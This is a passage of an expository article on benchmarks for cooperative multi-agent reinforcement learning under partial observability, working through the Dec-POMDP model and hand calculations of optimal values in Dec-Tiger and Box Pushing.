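# Benchmarks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability: What Dec-Tiger, Box Pushing, SMAC and Similar Tasks Test

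## What does an agent have to work out when it sees only part of the situation?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents are usually programs that control a robot, a game character or a network node. In most problems of practical interest, no agent sees everything. A warehouse robot sees through its own camera but not its neighbour's, and a unit in a strategy game sees only the enemies within a certain radius. Researchers call this partial observability, and over about twenty years they have built benchmarks, or standard tasks, for comparing learning methods under it. Three that come up often are Dec-Tiger, a puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors; Box Pushing, in which two robots move boxes on a small grid; and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set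 of battles in a commercial video game.

Agents can score high on such a task by keeping track of the hidden situation and of each other, or by settling into a routine that happens to work. Telling these apart requires an exact description of the problem, and nearly everyone in the field starts from the same one.

### The model

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, models agents that must cooperate when each sees only part of the situation. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) motivates the model with two robots clearing rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes both. Their sensors are unreliable and have a short range. Each robot knows its own battery level but not the other's, and neither can see where its partner is once they are far apart.

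| Element | What it is | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A fixed set, numbered 1 to n | The two robots |
| States | Every complete situation the environment can be in, with a probability for each as the starting point | Both positions, both battery levels, how full every bin is |
| Actions | Each agent's own list of options; the simultaneous choices form one joint action a | Move, pick up a bin, recharge |
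| Transitions | T(s, a, s′): the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′ | A move drains the battery by an uncertain amount |
| Observations | O(o, a, s′): the probability of each combination of private signals after the move to s′ | Own position and battery, plus bins and robots within range |
| Reward | R(s, a): one number for the whole team | High for a full large bin, low for a small one, negative for a flat battery |
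| Horizon or discount | The number of steps h, or a factor γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards in an endless task | The length of the shift |

At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, the environment changes, and each agent receives its own part of the observation. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. The team tries to maximize its expected total reward, which is discounted if the task has no end.

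Under this definition, an agent does not see its teammates' actions unless its observations happen to reveal them. It also does not see the reward while acting, because the reward could reveal information about the state that its observations do not contain. The model has no separate channel for messages, but agents can still communicate if the task lets them leave traces that others can observe. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark.

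### Histories

Suppose a robot's sensors show an empty corridor, but it passed an overflowing bin twenty steps ago. It can't choose its next action well from its current observation alone. An agent can base its actions only on its local history (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ), the sequence of its own actions and observations since the episode began. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every local history, and a joint policy consists of one policy per agent.

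A reactive policy uses only the latest observation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they do well where the problem is hardly partially observable or where the past does not help with the decision. An open-loop policy ignores observations altogether and follows a fixed sequence of actions that depends only on the time step and which agent it is. A recurrent policy uses a neural network with an internal memory, carried from step to step, that serves as a learned and imperfect summary of the history. Most learning methods for these tasks use recurrent networks or offer them as an option.

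### Why a belief about the state is not enough

A single agent can compress its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the best next action.

With two agents, the calculation fails at the update because transitions and observations depend on the joint action, and each robot knows only its own part of that action. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, in their survey of the model, *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of a shared belief state, since one agent's observations are not normally enough for a central estimate of the situation.

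Even an agent with a perfectly accurate belief about the state may not know what its partner has seen, and so what its partner will do. In an invented example, a full large bin is worth 5 to a pair of robots, a small bin is worth 2 to one robot alone, and a robot that goes to the large bin alone earns nothing. The first robot is 90% sure that the large bin is full. Its partner's policy is to go to the large bin only if it has seen that the bin is full.

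- In one case the robot's history implies a 50% chance that the bin is full and the partner has seen it, and a 40% chance that it is full and the partner has not. Going to the large bin is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, more than the small bin.
- In another case the split is 30% and 60%. Now the large bin is worth 1.5, and the robot should take the small one.

The robot's belief about the bin is 90% in both cases. Its best action changes only because its estimate of what the partner has seen is different.

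The partner is in the same position. It should come only if it expects the first robot to come too, which depends on what the first robot has seen and expects. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that agents that each model the others run into an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs. The Dec-POMDP literature mostly avoids this regress by taking the team designer's point of view. Once every agent's policy is fixed, each agent's local history determines the probability of every combination of state and teammates' histories.

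This is the idea behind the multi-agent belief. In its standard form, which Oliehoek and Amato take from earlier work on planning, it is a joint probability distribution bᵢ(s, q) over the state s and the policies q that the teammates will follow from now on. The two versions, over histories and over remaining policies, are closely tied. A deterministic policy is a tree that branches on each observation, so a teammate's observations so far determine which branch it is on, and the rest of that branch is its plan. The value to agent i of a plan qᵢ is then an ordinary weighted average:

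V(bᵢ, qᵢ) = Σ bᵢ(s, q) · V(s, q, qᵢ), summed over all states s and teammates' plans q.

An agent that has this distribution needs nothing else from its history to choose its best response. However, the distribution is defined only under some assumption about how teammates behave, and the task does not supply one. Teammates' policies also keep changing during learning, so what an agent has worked out about them goes out of date.

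### How hard the exact solution is

The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. In the benchmark version of the office task, each robot has three actions and two possible observations. Over four steps, a robot can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories, and a policy must choose an action for each, so there are 3¹⁵ policies, about 14 million. The pair has the square of that, about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. Over six steps, the pair has about 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ joint policies.

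Some methods are more efficient than enumeration, but the problem remains hard in the worst case. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, proved that finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. No algorithm can therefore solve all such problems in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time. The single-agent version with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved in exponential time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes this difference in complexity to the absence of a common belief state. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they would have a common belief state, and the problem would reduce to the single-agent one.

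Bernstein and colleagues prove their complexity result by turning a known hard puzzle, covering a huge grid with tiles whose edges must match, into a Dec-POMDP. The environment shows each of two agents one grid position, bit by bit, and each agent then names a tile for its position. The team avoids a penalty if the two tiles could belong to one valid covering. It can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if a valid covering of the whole grid exists and both agents follow it. While acting, an agent only has to remember its own position and name the tile that the covering assigns to it, without guessing which position its partner saw. All the difficulty lies in finding the covering beforehand. Papers often cite the complexity result as the reason cooperation under partial observability is hard, but it concerns the search for a joint policy and does not imply that every hard task requires reasoning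 about teammates during play.

### Three demands, and a way around two of them

A task may require an agent to remember facts about the environment, such as that the bin by the stairs was full or that the left corridor is a dead end. The agent would need to remember these facts even if it were alone, and they correspond to the state s in the multi-agent belief.

A task may require an agent to infer a teammate's private information, which is what the teammate has observed and the agent has not. For example, a robot that sees its partner turn towards the charging station can conclude that the partner's battery is low. Sometimes the inference is useful only because it tells the agent about the environment. If the partner comes back early from the east wing, the door there is probably locked, which matters even to a robot that doesn't plan to meet its partner.

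A task may also require an agent to predict a teammate's action, as when two robots must arrive at the large bin together. To do this, the agent often has to infer what the teammate has seen, but if the teammate makes its rounds on a fixed timetable, the agent can predict its action from the time.

Teammate inference covers both inferring teammates' private information and predicting their actions. Both usually require memory, because the evidence accumulates over time. So when a recurrent policy beats a reactive one, the result shows that memory helps, but not whether the memory holds facts about bins or about teammates.

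An agent doesn't need to hold an explicit belief to do any of this, since a policy is only a map from histories to actions. A task requires inference about teammates if the best policy acts differently after two histories that imply the same things about the environment, because they imply different things about a teammate. The two cases with the 90% belief are an example.

Agents that train together can often coordinate without inferring what their teammates have seen. Suppose that during training both robots settle into going to the large bin at every tenth step. This is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works because both robots follow it. Each robot can predict its partner's action from the clock, whatever the partner has seen. But on some tenth steps the bin is empty. How much worse a convention does than inference therefore depends on how useful the teammates' private information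 is in that task. A convention also cannot replace knowledge of features of the environment that change from episode to episode, such as which bins are full.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) shows how readily agents settle on predictable actions instead of inferring what others will do, even in a task designed to reward prediction. In its Prediction Game, four agents each pick an action and guess what the others will pick, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the guesses. Recurrent agents that saw their two neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97 on average. Blind agents without memory, which received no observations, not even their own past actions, scored 9.23. They could not infer anything about the other agents and had converged on actions that the others could count on.

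When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules, the scores of every type of agent fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, including those with sight and memory. Some drop is expected with unfamiliar partners, so a second experiment is more informative. It trained new agents from scratch alongside two partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point. Because the start was random, the learners could not rely on a prior agreement and had to infer the partners' position in the cycle from what they saw. Recurrent agents managed this, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Recurrent networks can thus learn to infer what their partners are doing when the task rules out a convention. The Prediction Game is a toy task, and these results don't show how often the established benchmarks also let agents rely on conventions instead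 of inference.

### Actors, critics and what they see in training

Many of the experiments on these benchmarks use actor-critic methods, which train two things at once. The actor is the policy itself, a neural network that turns an agent's history into a choice of action. The critic is a second network, which estimates how much reward the team can still expect. After each step the method compares what happened with what the critic had expected:

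δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received and V is the critic's estimate. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the method makes the actor somewhat more likely to repeat the action in similar circumstances. If δ is negative, less likely. The critic learns from the same error, so its estimates improve as the actors change.

After training, an agent needs only its actor to choose actions, so the critic, which estimates future reward, can be discarded. The critic can therefore use information that no agent will have when acting. In a simulator, that can include all the agents' observations and even the true state. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training uses team-wide information but each agent then acts on its local history alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes it as the dominant approach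 to cooperative tasks. The idea is older than the deep-learning methods, since planners had long computed a joint policy in one place and given each agent its part. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the phrase has no formal definition. It also covers methods without such a critic. For example, QMIX, a common alternative on the StarCraft tasks, learns a value estimate for each agent and combines them during training into one estimate for the team.

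*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of critic by the information they use. A decentralised critic uses one agent's local history, a joint-history critic uses the histories of all the agents, a state critic uses only the true state, and a history-state critic uses both the true state and the joint history. All four estimate the reward that the team can expect from its current policies. Two widely used methods build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. IPPO, or independent PPO, uses decentralised critics, and MAPPO, or multi-agent PPO, uses a centralised one.

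## What does Dec-Tiger test?

Dec-Tiger is the smallest of the three tasks, with two states, three actions and two sounds the agents can hear. Researchers can calculate the value of almost any strategy in a few lines of arithmetic, so they can measure separately how much the agents gain by remembering what they have heard and how much they lose because neither hears what the other hears.

### The rules

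The single-agent tiger puzzle dates from 1998. Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted it for two agents in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003) to test a planning algorithm.

The two agents face two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely at the start. At every step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. They choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice. If both listen, each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. Their errors are independent, so one agent may hear "left" while the other hears "right". If either agent opens a door, each agent then hears "left" or "right" with equal probability, wherever the tiger is.

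| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

These rewards favour acting together. The team earns about twice as much when both agents open the treasure door as when one opens it and the other listens. The largest penalties come when only one agent opens the tiger's door, and they are about twice the penalty for both opening it.

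In the original version, opening a door places the tiger and the treasure behind the doors at random again, and play continues until the steps run out. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the agents observe neither the attack nor the penalty, so an agent doesn't know when it has opened the tiger's door. They remark that it would arguably be more natural to end the episode there, or to show the agents what they found. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) describe the same restarting game in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*. Reinforcement learning researchers, including Lyu and colleagues, have also used a version that ends when the first door is opened. The optimal values in the planning literature are for the restarting version, and the two versions differ in which bad strategies a learner is prone to adopt.

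### Three steps by hand

With three steps to play, the best plan is for each agent to listen twice. If it hears the tiger behind the same door both times, it opens the other door. Otherwise, it listens again.

Suppose the tiger is on the left. An agent hears "left" twice with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, "right" twice with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. Because the agents' sounds are independent, the probabilities multiply:

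| Last step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | 20 | 10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.3685 | 9 | 3.32 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.13 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.03 |

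The contributions add up to 9.19. The first two steps each give a reward of −2, which leaves 5.19, and by symmetry the result is the same with the tiger on the right. This matches the optimal value of 5.1908 that Oliehoek and colleagues computed. Seuken and Zilberstein count 4,782,969 joint policies for the three-step game, few enough for a computer to check them all.

Opening different doors happens in only about one game in thirty, yet it costs the team more than all the other mishaps together.

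### What sharing and remembering are worth

If the agents can hear each other's sounds, they have four sounds between them after two steps of listening. They follow the majority, or listen again if the sounds split two–two. The majority is right with probability 0.890 and wrong with probability 0.012, and the sounds split evenly with probability 0.098. Since the agents always choose the same action, the last step is worth 0.890 × 20 − 0.012 × 50 − 0.098 × 2 = 17.02. Subtracting 4 for the two earlier steps of listening gives 13.02 for the whole game.

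In the other direction, take away the agents' memory, so that each knows only the time step and the latest sound. One sound each is not enough to open a door on:

- If both agents open according to their latest sound, they find the treasure together with probability 0.7225, the tiger together with probability 0.0225, and different doors with probability 0.255. The step is worth −12.2.
- If one agent opens and the other always listens, the step is worth 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5.
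- If both listen, it is worth −2.

The remaining combinations, such as opening only on "left", are also worse than listening. The best memoryless team listens three times and scores −6.

| What each agent knows when it acts | Best value over three steps |
|---|---|
| Where the tiger is | 60 |
| Both agents' sounds so far | 13.02 |
| Its own sounds so far | 5.19 |
| The time step and its latest sound | −6 |
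| The time step only | −6 |

The drop from 60 to 13.02 occurs because the tiger is hidden and the agents' hearing is unreliable, and a single agent that heard both agents' sounds would lose the same amount. The further drop of 7.82, from 13.02 to 5.19, occurs because each agent hears only its own sounds. Reasoning about the teammate cannot recover this loss, because the agents cannot tell each other what they heard. An agent can only choose its actions so that the loss is no larger.

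Memory accounts for the 11.19 difference between 5.19 and −6, and the agents need very little of it. At the last step, an agent needs to know only whether the previous sound matched the latest one. The bottom two rows are equal, so over this horizon a reactive policy, which uses only the latest sound, does no better than an open-loop one, even though each sound is right 85% of the time.

### What an agent can infer about its teammate

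Nair and colleagues built their algorithm on the history form of the multi-agent belief. In Dec-Tiger, this belief gives a probability to every combination of the tiger's position and the sounds the teammate has heard. Here is that belief for an agent that has heard "left" twice and whose teammate follows the three-step plan, with the rewards for the agent's two serious options.

| Tiger | Teammate heard | Probability | Teammate's action | Reward for opening right | Reward for listening |
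|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "left" twice | 0.7007 | Opens right | 20 | 9 |
| Left | One of each | 0.2473 | Listens | 9 | −2 |
| Left | "right" twice | 0.0218 | Opens left | −100 | −101 |
| Right | "left" twice | 0.0007 | Opens right | −50 | −101 |
| Right | One of each | 0.0077 | Listens | −101 | −2 |
| Right | "right" twice | 0.0218 | Opens left | −100 | 9 |

An agent that has heard "left" twice is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only 70% sure that its teammate also heard "left" twice. With probability 0.26 the teammate heard one of each and is about to listen. The agent should open the right-hand door, because the expected reward is 11.1, compared with 3.7 for listening. An agent that heard one of each gives each tiger position a probability of one half. Its expected reward is still 3.7 for listening, because the teammate will probably open the correct door on its own,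 but −42.3 for opening the right-hand door.

In this case, thinking about the teammate changes the estimated value but not the choice, since an agent that is 97% sure should open even if its teammate always listens. The four-step game is different. There the optimal policy, which Oliehoek and colleagues list in full, is to listen three times and open only if all three sounds agree. Consider an agent that has heard "left" twice and "right" once:

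- It is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. If its teammate were certain to make the same choice, opening the right door would be worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, against −2 for listening. The agent should open.
- In fact its teammate has its own three sounds, and opens only if they all agree. Opening is then worth −1.95 and listening 4.42. The agent should listen.

How cautious an agent should be depends on how likely its teammate is to take a different action. Two agents that treated their private evidence as common knowledge would open doors too early.

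Still, this teammate inference is undemanding. While both agents have only listened, Dec-Tiger does not meet the first section's test for requiring such inference, because no two histories imply the same things about the tiger but different things about the teammate. Given the tiger's position, the two agents' sounds are independent, so an agent's belief about the tiger determines its belief about what the teammate heard. Reasoning about the teammate is needed only to set the threshold for opening a door, which a planner or a training run can do in advance. During play, the agent counts "left" and "right" sounds and compares the count with the threshold.

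### Longer games

Restarting complicates this, because an agent's belief about the tiger then depends on what it infers its teammate just did. Suppose an agent heard one "left" and one "right" and listened at the third step, while its teammate opened a door with probability 0.745. If the teammate opened a door, the tiger was placed at random again and the next sound is noise. When the agent then hears "left", the tiger is on the left with probability 0.745 × 0.5 + 0.255 × 0.85 = 0.59. An agent that ignored the chance that its teammate had opened a door would put it at 0.85.

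After each three-step round, the best policies avoid the problem by having the agents ignore everything they have heard, including the sound that follows the third step. The agents can do this because the tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door. If someone opened a door, that reset the tiger's position at random. If both agents listened on the third step, both had already heard mixed sounds, which are equally likely for either position. Two rounds have a value of 2 × 5.19 = 10.38.

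*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) reports the values of the best known policies for longer games, along with upper bounds. For games of 6 to 10, 12 and 15 steps, the best known value equals the upper bound, so it is optimal. Each of these optimal values is a sum of the values of shorter games.

| Steps | Optimal value | A policy that reaches it |
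|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 | Listen twice, open if both sounds agree |
| 4 | 4.80 | Listen three times, open if all three agree |
| 5 | 7.03 | Listen four times, open if at least three agree |
| 6 | 10.38 | 3 steps + 3 steps |
| 7 | 9.99 | 3 + 4 |
| 8 | 12.22 | 3 + 5 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 3 + 3 + 3 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 3 + 3 + 4 |
| 12 | 20.76 | Four rounds of 3 |
| 15 | 25.95 | Five rounds of 3 |

The five-step value comes from the same hand calculation as the three-step one. It must be optimal to at least two decimals, because following a three-step round with a better five-step policy would give a higher value than the known eight-step optimum.

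The optimal value doesn't rise steadily with the horizon, because the agents must act at every step and even listening, the safest action, has a reward of −2. The value is lower with four steps than with three. Anyone comparing scores from papers that use different horizons should divide each score by the number of steps, but the results will still depend on the remainder when the horizon is divided by three.

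Beyond 15 steps, there is a gap between the best policy in the comparison by Koops and colleagues and their upper bound. The best policy is worth 29.12 over 20 steps, where the bound is 38.28, and 81.03 over 50 steps, where the bound is 101.32. Joining rounds gives better policies, worth 32.98 over 20 steps (five rounds of three steps and one of five) and 84.89 over 50 (fifteen rounds of three and one of five). The search missed these because it covered only policies that use at most the last three sounds, and the five-step round needs four. Koops and colleagues mention that better 50-step policies exist for agents that remember four sounds.

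Their restriction to the last few sounds doubles as an experiment on memory. These are the best values their searches found for each length of memory, when the agents also know the time step:

| Steps | Last sound only | Last two sounds | Last three sounds | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −10.68 | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| 7 | −12.68 | 8.38 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| 8 | −14.68 | 7.25 | 8.36 | 12.22 |
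| 9 | −16.68 | 15.57 | 15.57 | 15.57 |
| 10 | −18.68 | 13.57 | 15.18 | 15.18 |

When the number of steps is a multiple of three, the agents can play optimally by tracking the step number and remembering only two sounds each. Neither has to work out whether its teammate opened a door. Their agreement to start afresh every third step is a convention in the sense used in the first section.

The column for a single sound contains a small surprise. Listening six times would cost 12, and the search found a policy that loses only 10.68. One way to get that score is to use the tiger as a notepad:

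1. Both agents listen.
2. The first agent opens the right door if it heard "left", and otherwise listens. The second agent listens. This step is worth −4.75 on average. However, the tiger now tends to stay put when it is on the right and to get reshuffled when it is on the left, so it ends up on the right with probability 0.675.
3. Both agents listen.
4. Each agent opens the left door if its latest sound was "right", and otherwise listens. Because the tiger is now more often on the right, this is worth +2.07.

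The expected reward over the four steps is −6.68 instead of −8, and two more steps of listening bring the total to −10.68. Neither agent remembers anything, but the tiger's position carries some of the information from the second step to the fourth. This strategy needs at least four steps, so a memoryless team can't beat −6 in the three-step game.

### Agreeing on a door without listening

Some variants of the task reward a convention even more directly. Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward table that changes one entry: if both agents open the right-hand door and find the tiger, the reward is 0 instead of −50. Two agents that always open that door together then earn 20 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 10 per step. Over two steps they average 20 while ignoring the sounds completely, and no policy does better, because a team that starts by listening can get at most −2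 + 20 = 18.

Their algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the other's fixed, and with the second reward table it sometimes stopped at a worse policy. This can happen when both agents always listen, which scores −4 over two steps. If one agent opens the right-hand door while the other listens, that step is worth (9 − 101) / 2 = −46 on average, so neither can improve on −4 unless both change together. Restarting the algorithm from other random policies solved the problem.

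Oliehoek and colleagues used a variant in which the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8. The optimal value is 5.84 for three steps and 11.19 for four. The agents can achieve the four-step value by both opening the right door on the first step, which earns 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6 on average. The game then restarts with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, and this ordinary three-step game has an optimal value of 5.19.

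### When an opened door ends the episode

In the ending version with the original rewards, agents can get stuck opening the same door without listening. If both open the left door at the first step, they find the treasure half the time and the tiger half the time, so they average (20 − 50) / 2 = −15 and the episode ends. Good play is worth about 7, since the five-step round works here too, but neither agent can improve on −15 by changing only its own action. An agent that listens while its teammate opens the left door gets −46 on average, and one that opens the right door gets −100.

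A chance preference early in training can therefore grow. If one agent happens to favour the left door, its teammate's best response at that step soon becomes opening the left door too, which reinforces the first agent's preference. If the time limit is eight steps or more, opening the same door without knowing where the tiger is even scores better on average than listening until time runs out, which loses 2 points of reward per step.

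Suppose both agents listen for a fixed number of steps, then each opens the door that most of its own sounds point to, using the latest sound to break a tie.

| Steps of listening | Chance that one agent picks the treasure door | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (agreed door) | 50% | −15 |
| 1 | 85% | −14.2 |
| 2 | 85% | −16.2 |
| 3 | 93.9% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 93.9% | −1.95 |
| 5 | 97.3% | 3.7 |

The first step of listening gains almost nothing, because the agents now disagree about the door a quarter of the time and lose 100 when they do. The second lowers the return by 2 without making either agent more accurate. Only with the third does the strategy become clearly better than opening an agreed door without listening. Past five steps, the listening penalty outweighs the extra accuracy, and the return with seven is 3.1. A learning algorithm that changes its policies gradually, and judges each change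 by the rewards it has just seen, gets little signal to move from no listening to three steps of it.

The agents also rarely experience what happens when they both keep listening. If each still listens at random one time in ten, both listen for the first two steps in only one episode out of 10,000. A critic that receives only the state can't help, because the tiger is in the same place whether or not the agents have listened.

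An easier path starts with both agents always listening. If one agent switches to opening a door after two sounds that agree, while its teammate keeps listening, the value of the three-step game rises from −6 to −0.28. If the teammate then adopts the same rule, the value rises to 5.19. The restarting version favours this path because opening the same door without listening gives an average reward of −15 at every step, while listening gives −2. A method that fails on the ending version may have failed to explore rather than failed to remember, and its final score of about −15 would fit either failure. A reader who knows only that the task was "Dec-Tiger" cannot tell which version the method was tested on, and so which difficulty it faced.

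### What never comes up

An agent in Dec-Tiger hears only the tiger and never observes its teammate. While both agents listen, neither affects what the other hears. If one opens a door, the tiger's position is reset and the other agent hears one random sound instead of an informative one, but a random "left" is the same observation as a true one. Agents therefore can't watch each other for clues or signal to each other through their actions.

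The two office robots, by contrast, can learn from each other's movements. In Dec-Tiger, the agents have no positions and nothing to carry, and they cannot block or help each other before they open a door.

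## What do Box Pushing and the other small robot and grid tasks test?

In Box Pushing, the two agents are robots on a grid. They can block each other, they can see each other when face to face, and one of the boxes is too heavy for either to move alone. Roboticists had studied box-pushing tasks since the 1990s. Seuken and Zilberstein (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, first published in 2007, turned the problem into a Dec-POMDP because the existing benchmarks had become too easy for their planning algorithm. Dec-Tiger, for instance, has only two possible observations per agent.

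### The planning version

Each robot can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay. A robot that moves forward into a small box pushes it one cell. The large box moves only if both robots push it on the same step. Moving forward fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. After every step, each robot sees what is in the cell ahead of it: nothing, a wall, the other robot, a small box or the large box. Unlike the sounds in Dec-Tiger, this observation is never wrong.

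The team earns 10 for each small box that reaches the goal area and 100 for the large one. It loses 0.1 per robot on every step, and 5 whenever a robot runs into a wall or a box that it can't move. Once a box reaches the goal, everything returns to its starting position and play continues until the steps run out.

The standard grid has three rows and four columns. The top row is the goal. The middle row holds a large box, two cells wide, with a small box on each side. The robots start at the two ends of the bottom row, facing each other. They can't pass each other, so they have six possible pairs of positions, each with sixteen possible pairs of directions. Adding the four ways a round can end gives 100 states.

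Seuken and Zilberstein reported these values for short games and called them preliminary:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their planner | −0.20 | 17.60 | 65.68 | 97.91 | 100.64 | 117.63 | 133.12 | 182.92 | 186.95 | 189.32 |
| Random actions | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.75 | −1.69 | −2.67 | −3.73 | −4.84 | −5.97 | −7.12 | −8.30 |

With two steps, each robot can turn towards the small box beside it and push. The value of 17.60 is 2 × 0.9 × 10 minus a time penalty of 0.4, which implies that moving forward can fail but turning cannot. From three steps on, the large box is the better target. The value jumps at four steps, because a late robot has time to catch up, and again at eight, because there is time for a second delivery.

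### What the robots need to know in three steps

In the best three-step plan, each robot moves forward one cell to get below its half of the large box, turns to face the box, and pushes. The outcome depends on whether the first moves succeed.

| After the first step | Probability | Last step | Average reward for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots moved | 0.81 | Both push the large box | 80.1 |
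| One robot moved | 0.18 | The robot left behind pushes its small box, and the other stays still | 9 |
| Neither moved | 0.01 | Each pushes a small box | 18 |

The 80.1 is 0.81 × 100 for a successful joint push, minus 0.18 × 5 for the cases where one robot's push fails and the other runs into the box. The rewards, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 66.68, and subtracting 0.6 for the time leaves 66.08.

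To follow this plan, a robot has to remember what it saw one step earlier, before it turned. When it is about to push, it sees the large box ahead whether or not the other robot has arrived. If it saw the other robot before turning, it should push. If it saw an empty cell, its teammate is still in the corner, and pushing alone would bring an average penalty of 4.5. Lyu and colleagues' 2024 comparison of critics lists Box Pushing among the tasks in which an agent must estimate where its teammate is to act optimally, and this is an example. Dec-Tiger has no equivalent requirement while both agents listen.

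The memory is worth very little, however:

- If both robots use it, the team earns 66.08.
- If only one does, the team earns 65.68, which is exactly the value that Seuken and Zilberstein's planner reached.
- If neither does, the team earns 65.27.

In the last case the robots can ignore their observations. Each moves forward, turns and pushes whatever is there. This open-loop routine earns almost 99% of the optimum, because the robots usually do arrive together and because the penalty for pushing alone is small compared with the reward for the large box.

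Observations matter more in longer games, since a robot without them can't tell whether the last push worked and the game restarted. For these games, Koops and colleagues computed policies that use at most the last three observations and the time step.

| Steps | Seuken and Zilberstein | Koops and colleagues | Upper bound for any policy | If both robots saw the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 415.25 | 475.0 | 476.4 | 511.1 |
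| 50 | 1051.82 | 1209.8 | 1218.4 | 1306.2 |
| 100 | 2112.05 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 2628.1 |

In Box Pushing over 100 steps, a longer memory could add at most 20 points to the team's reward, or less than 1%, and seeing the whole grid at every step would add about 8%. In the three-step Dec-Tiger game, the agents earn 5.19 and would earn 60 if they knew where the tiger was. Both tasks are partially observable, but the hidden information reduces the reward by a much smaller share in Box Pushing.

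### Waiting or pushing

On a larger grid, the robots may never see each other on the way to the large box. Suppose each starts three cells below its half of the box, facing it. Each needs two successful moves to reach the cell directly below the box, where it can push. Once there, it sees only the large box.

Each robot completes its two moves with probability 0.9² = 0.81 in two steps and 0.97 within three. For an outside observer, the probability that both robots are in place is therefore 0.66 after two steps and 0.94 after three. A robot that has arrived knows its own position, so from its point of view the probability that both are in place is 0.81 after two steps and 0.97 after three.

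Should it push at once or wait a step? Compare two rules that the robots could agree on in advance:

1. Under the first, each robot pushes as soon as it faces the box. In 66% of cases both are there after two steps, and the team gains a step over waiting. In 31% of cases only one is there, and it loses 4.5 on average by pushing alone. That costs the team 1.4 points overall.
2. Under the second, nobody pushes until the fourth step. The team avoids the 1.4 points in penalties but gives up two-thirds of a step on average.

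Waiting is therefore better only if each step of delay loses less than about 2.1 points. In the planning version, the game restarts after each delivery and the best known policies earn about 24 points per step, so the robots should push at once. If the episode instead ended with the delivery and used a discount factor of 0.98 per step, a step of delay would lose about 2 points, and waiting and pushing at once would be almost equally good. Whether caution about the teammate matters depends on the reward scheme, which papers often leave to an appendix.

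A robot can also learn from a push that doesn't move the box. If it pushes on the third step and the box stays put, either one of the pushes failed or the teammate wasn't there. The probability that the teammate was there drops from 81% to 45%. But a late teammate has had another step to arrive, so the probability that it is there now is 92%, and the robot should push again. The robot's best action stays the same even though its estimate of where its teammate is changes a lot from step to step.

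### One name for several tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers have changed Box Pushing in ways that its name doesn't show. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses Small Box Pushing, a variant with no large box, on grids of several sizes and with two or three robots. The team gets 100 and the episode ends as soon as any small box reaches the goal, with a discount factor of 0.98 per step.

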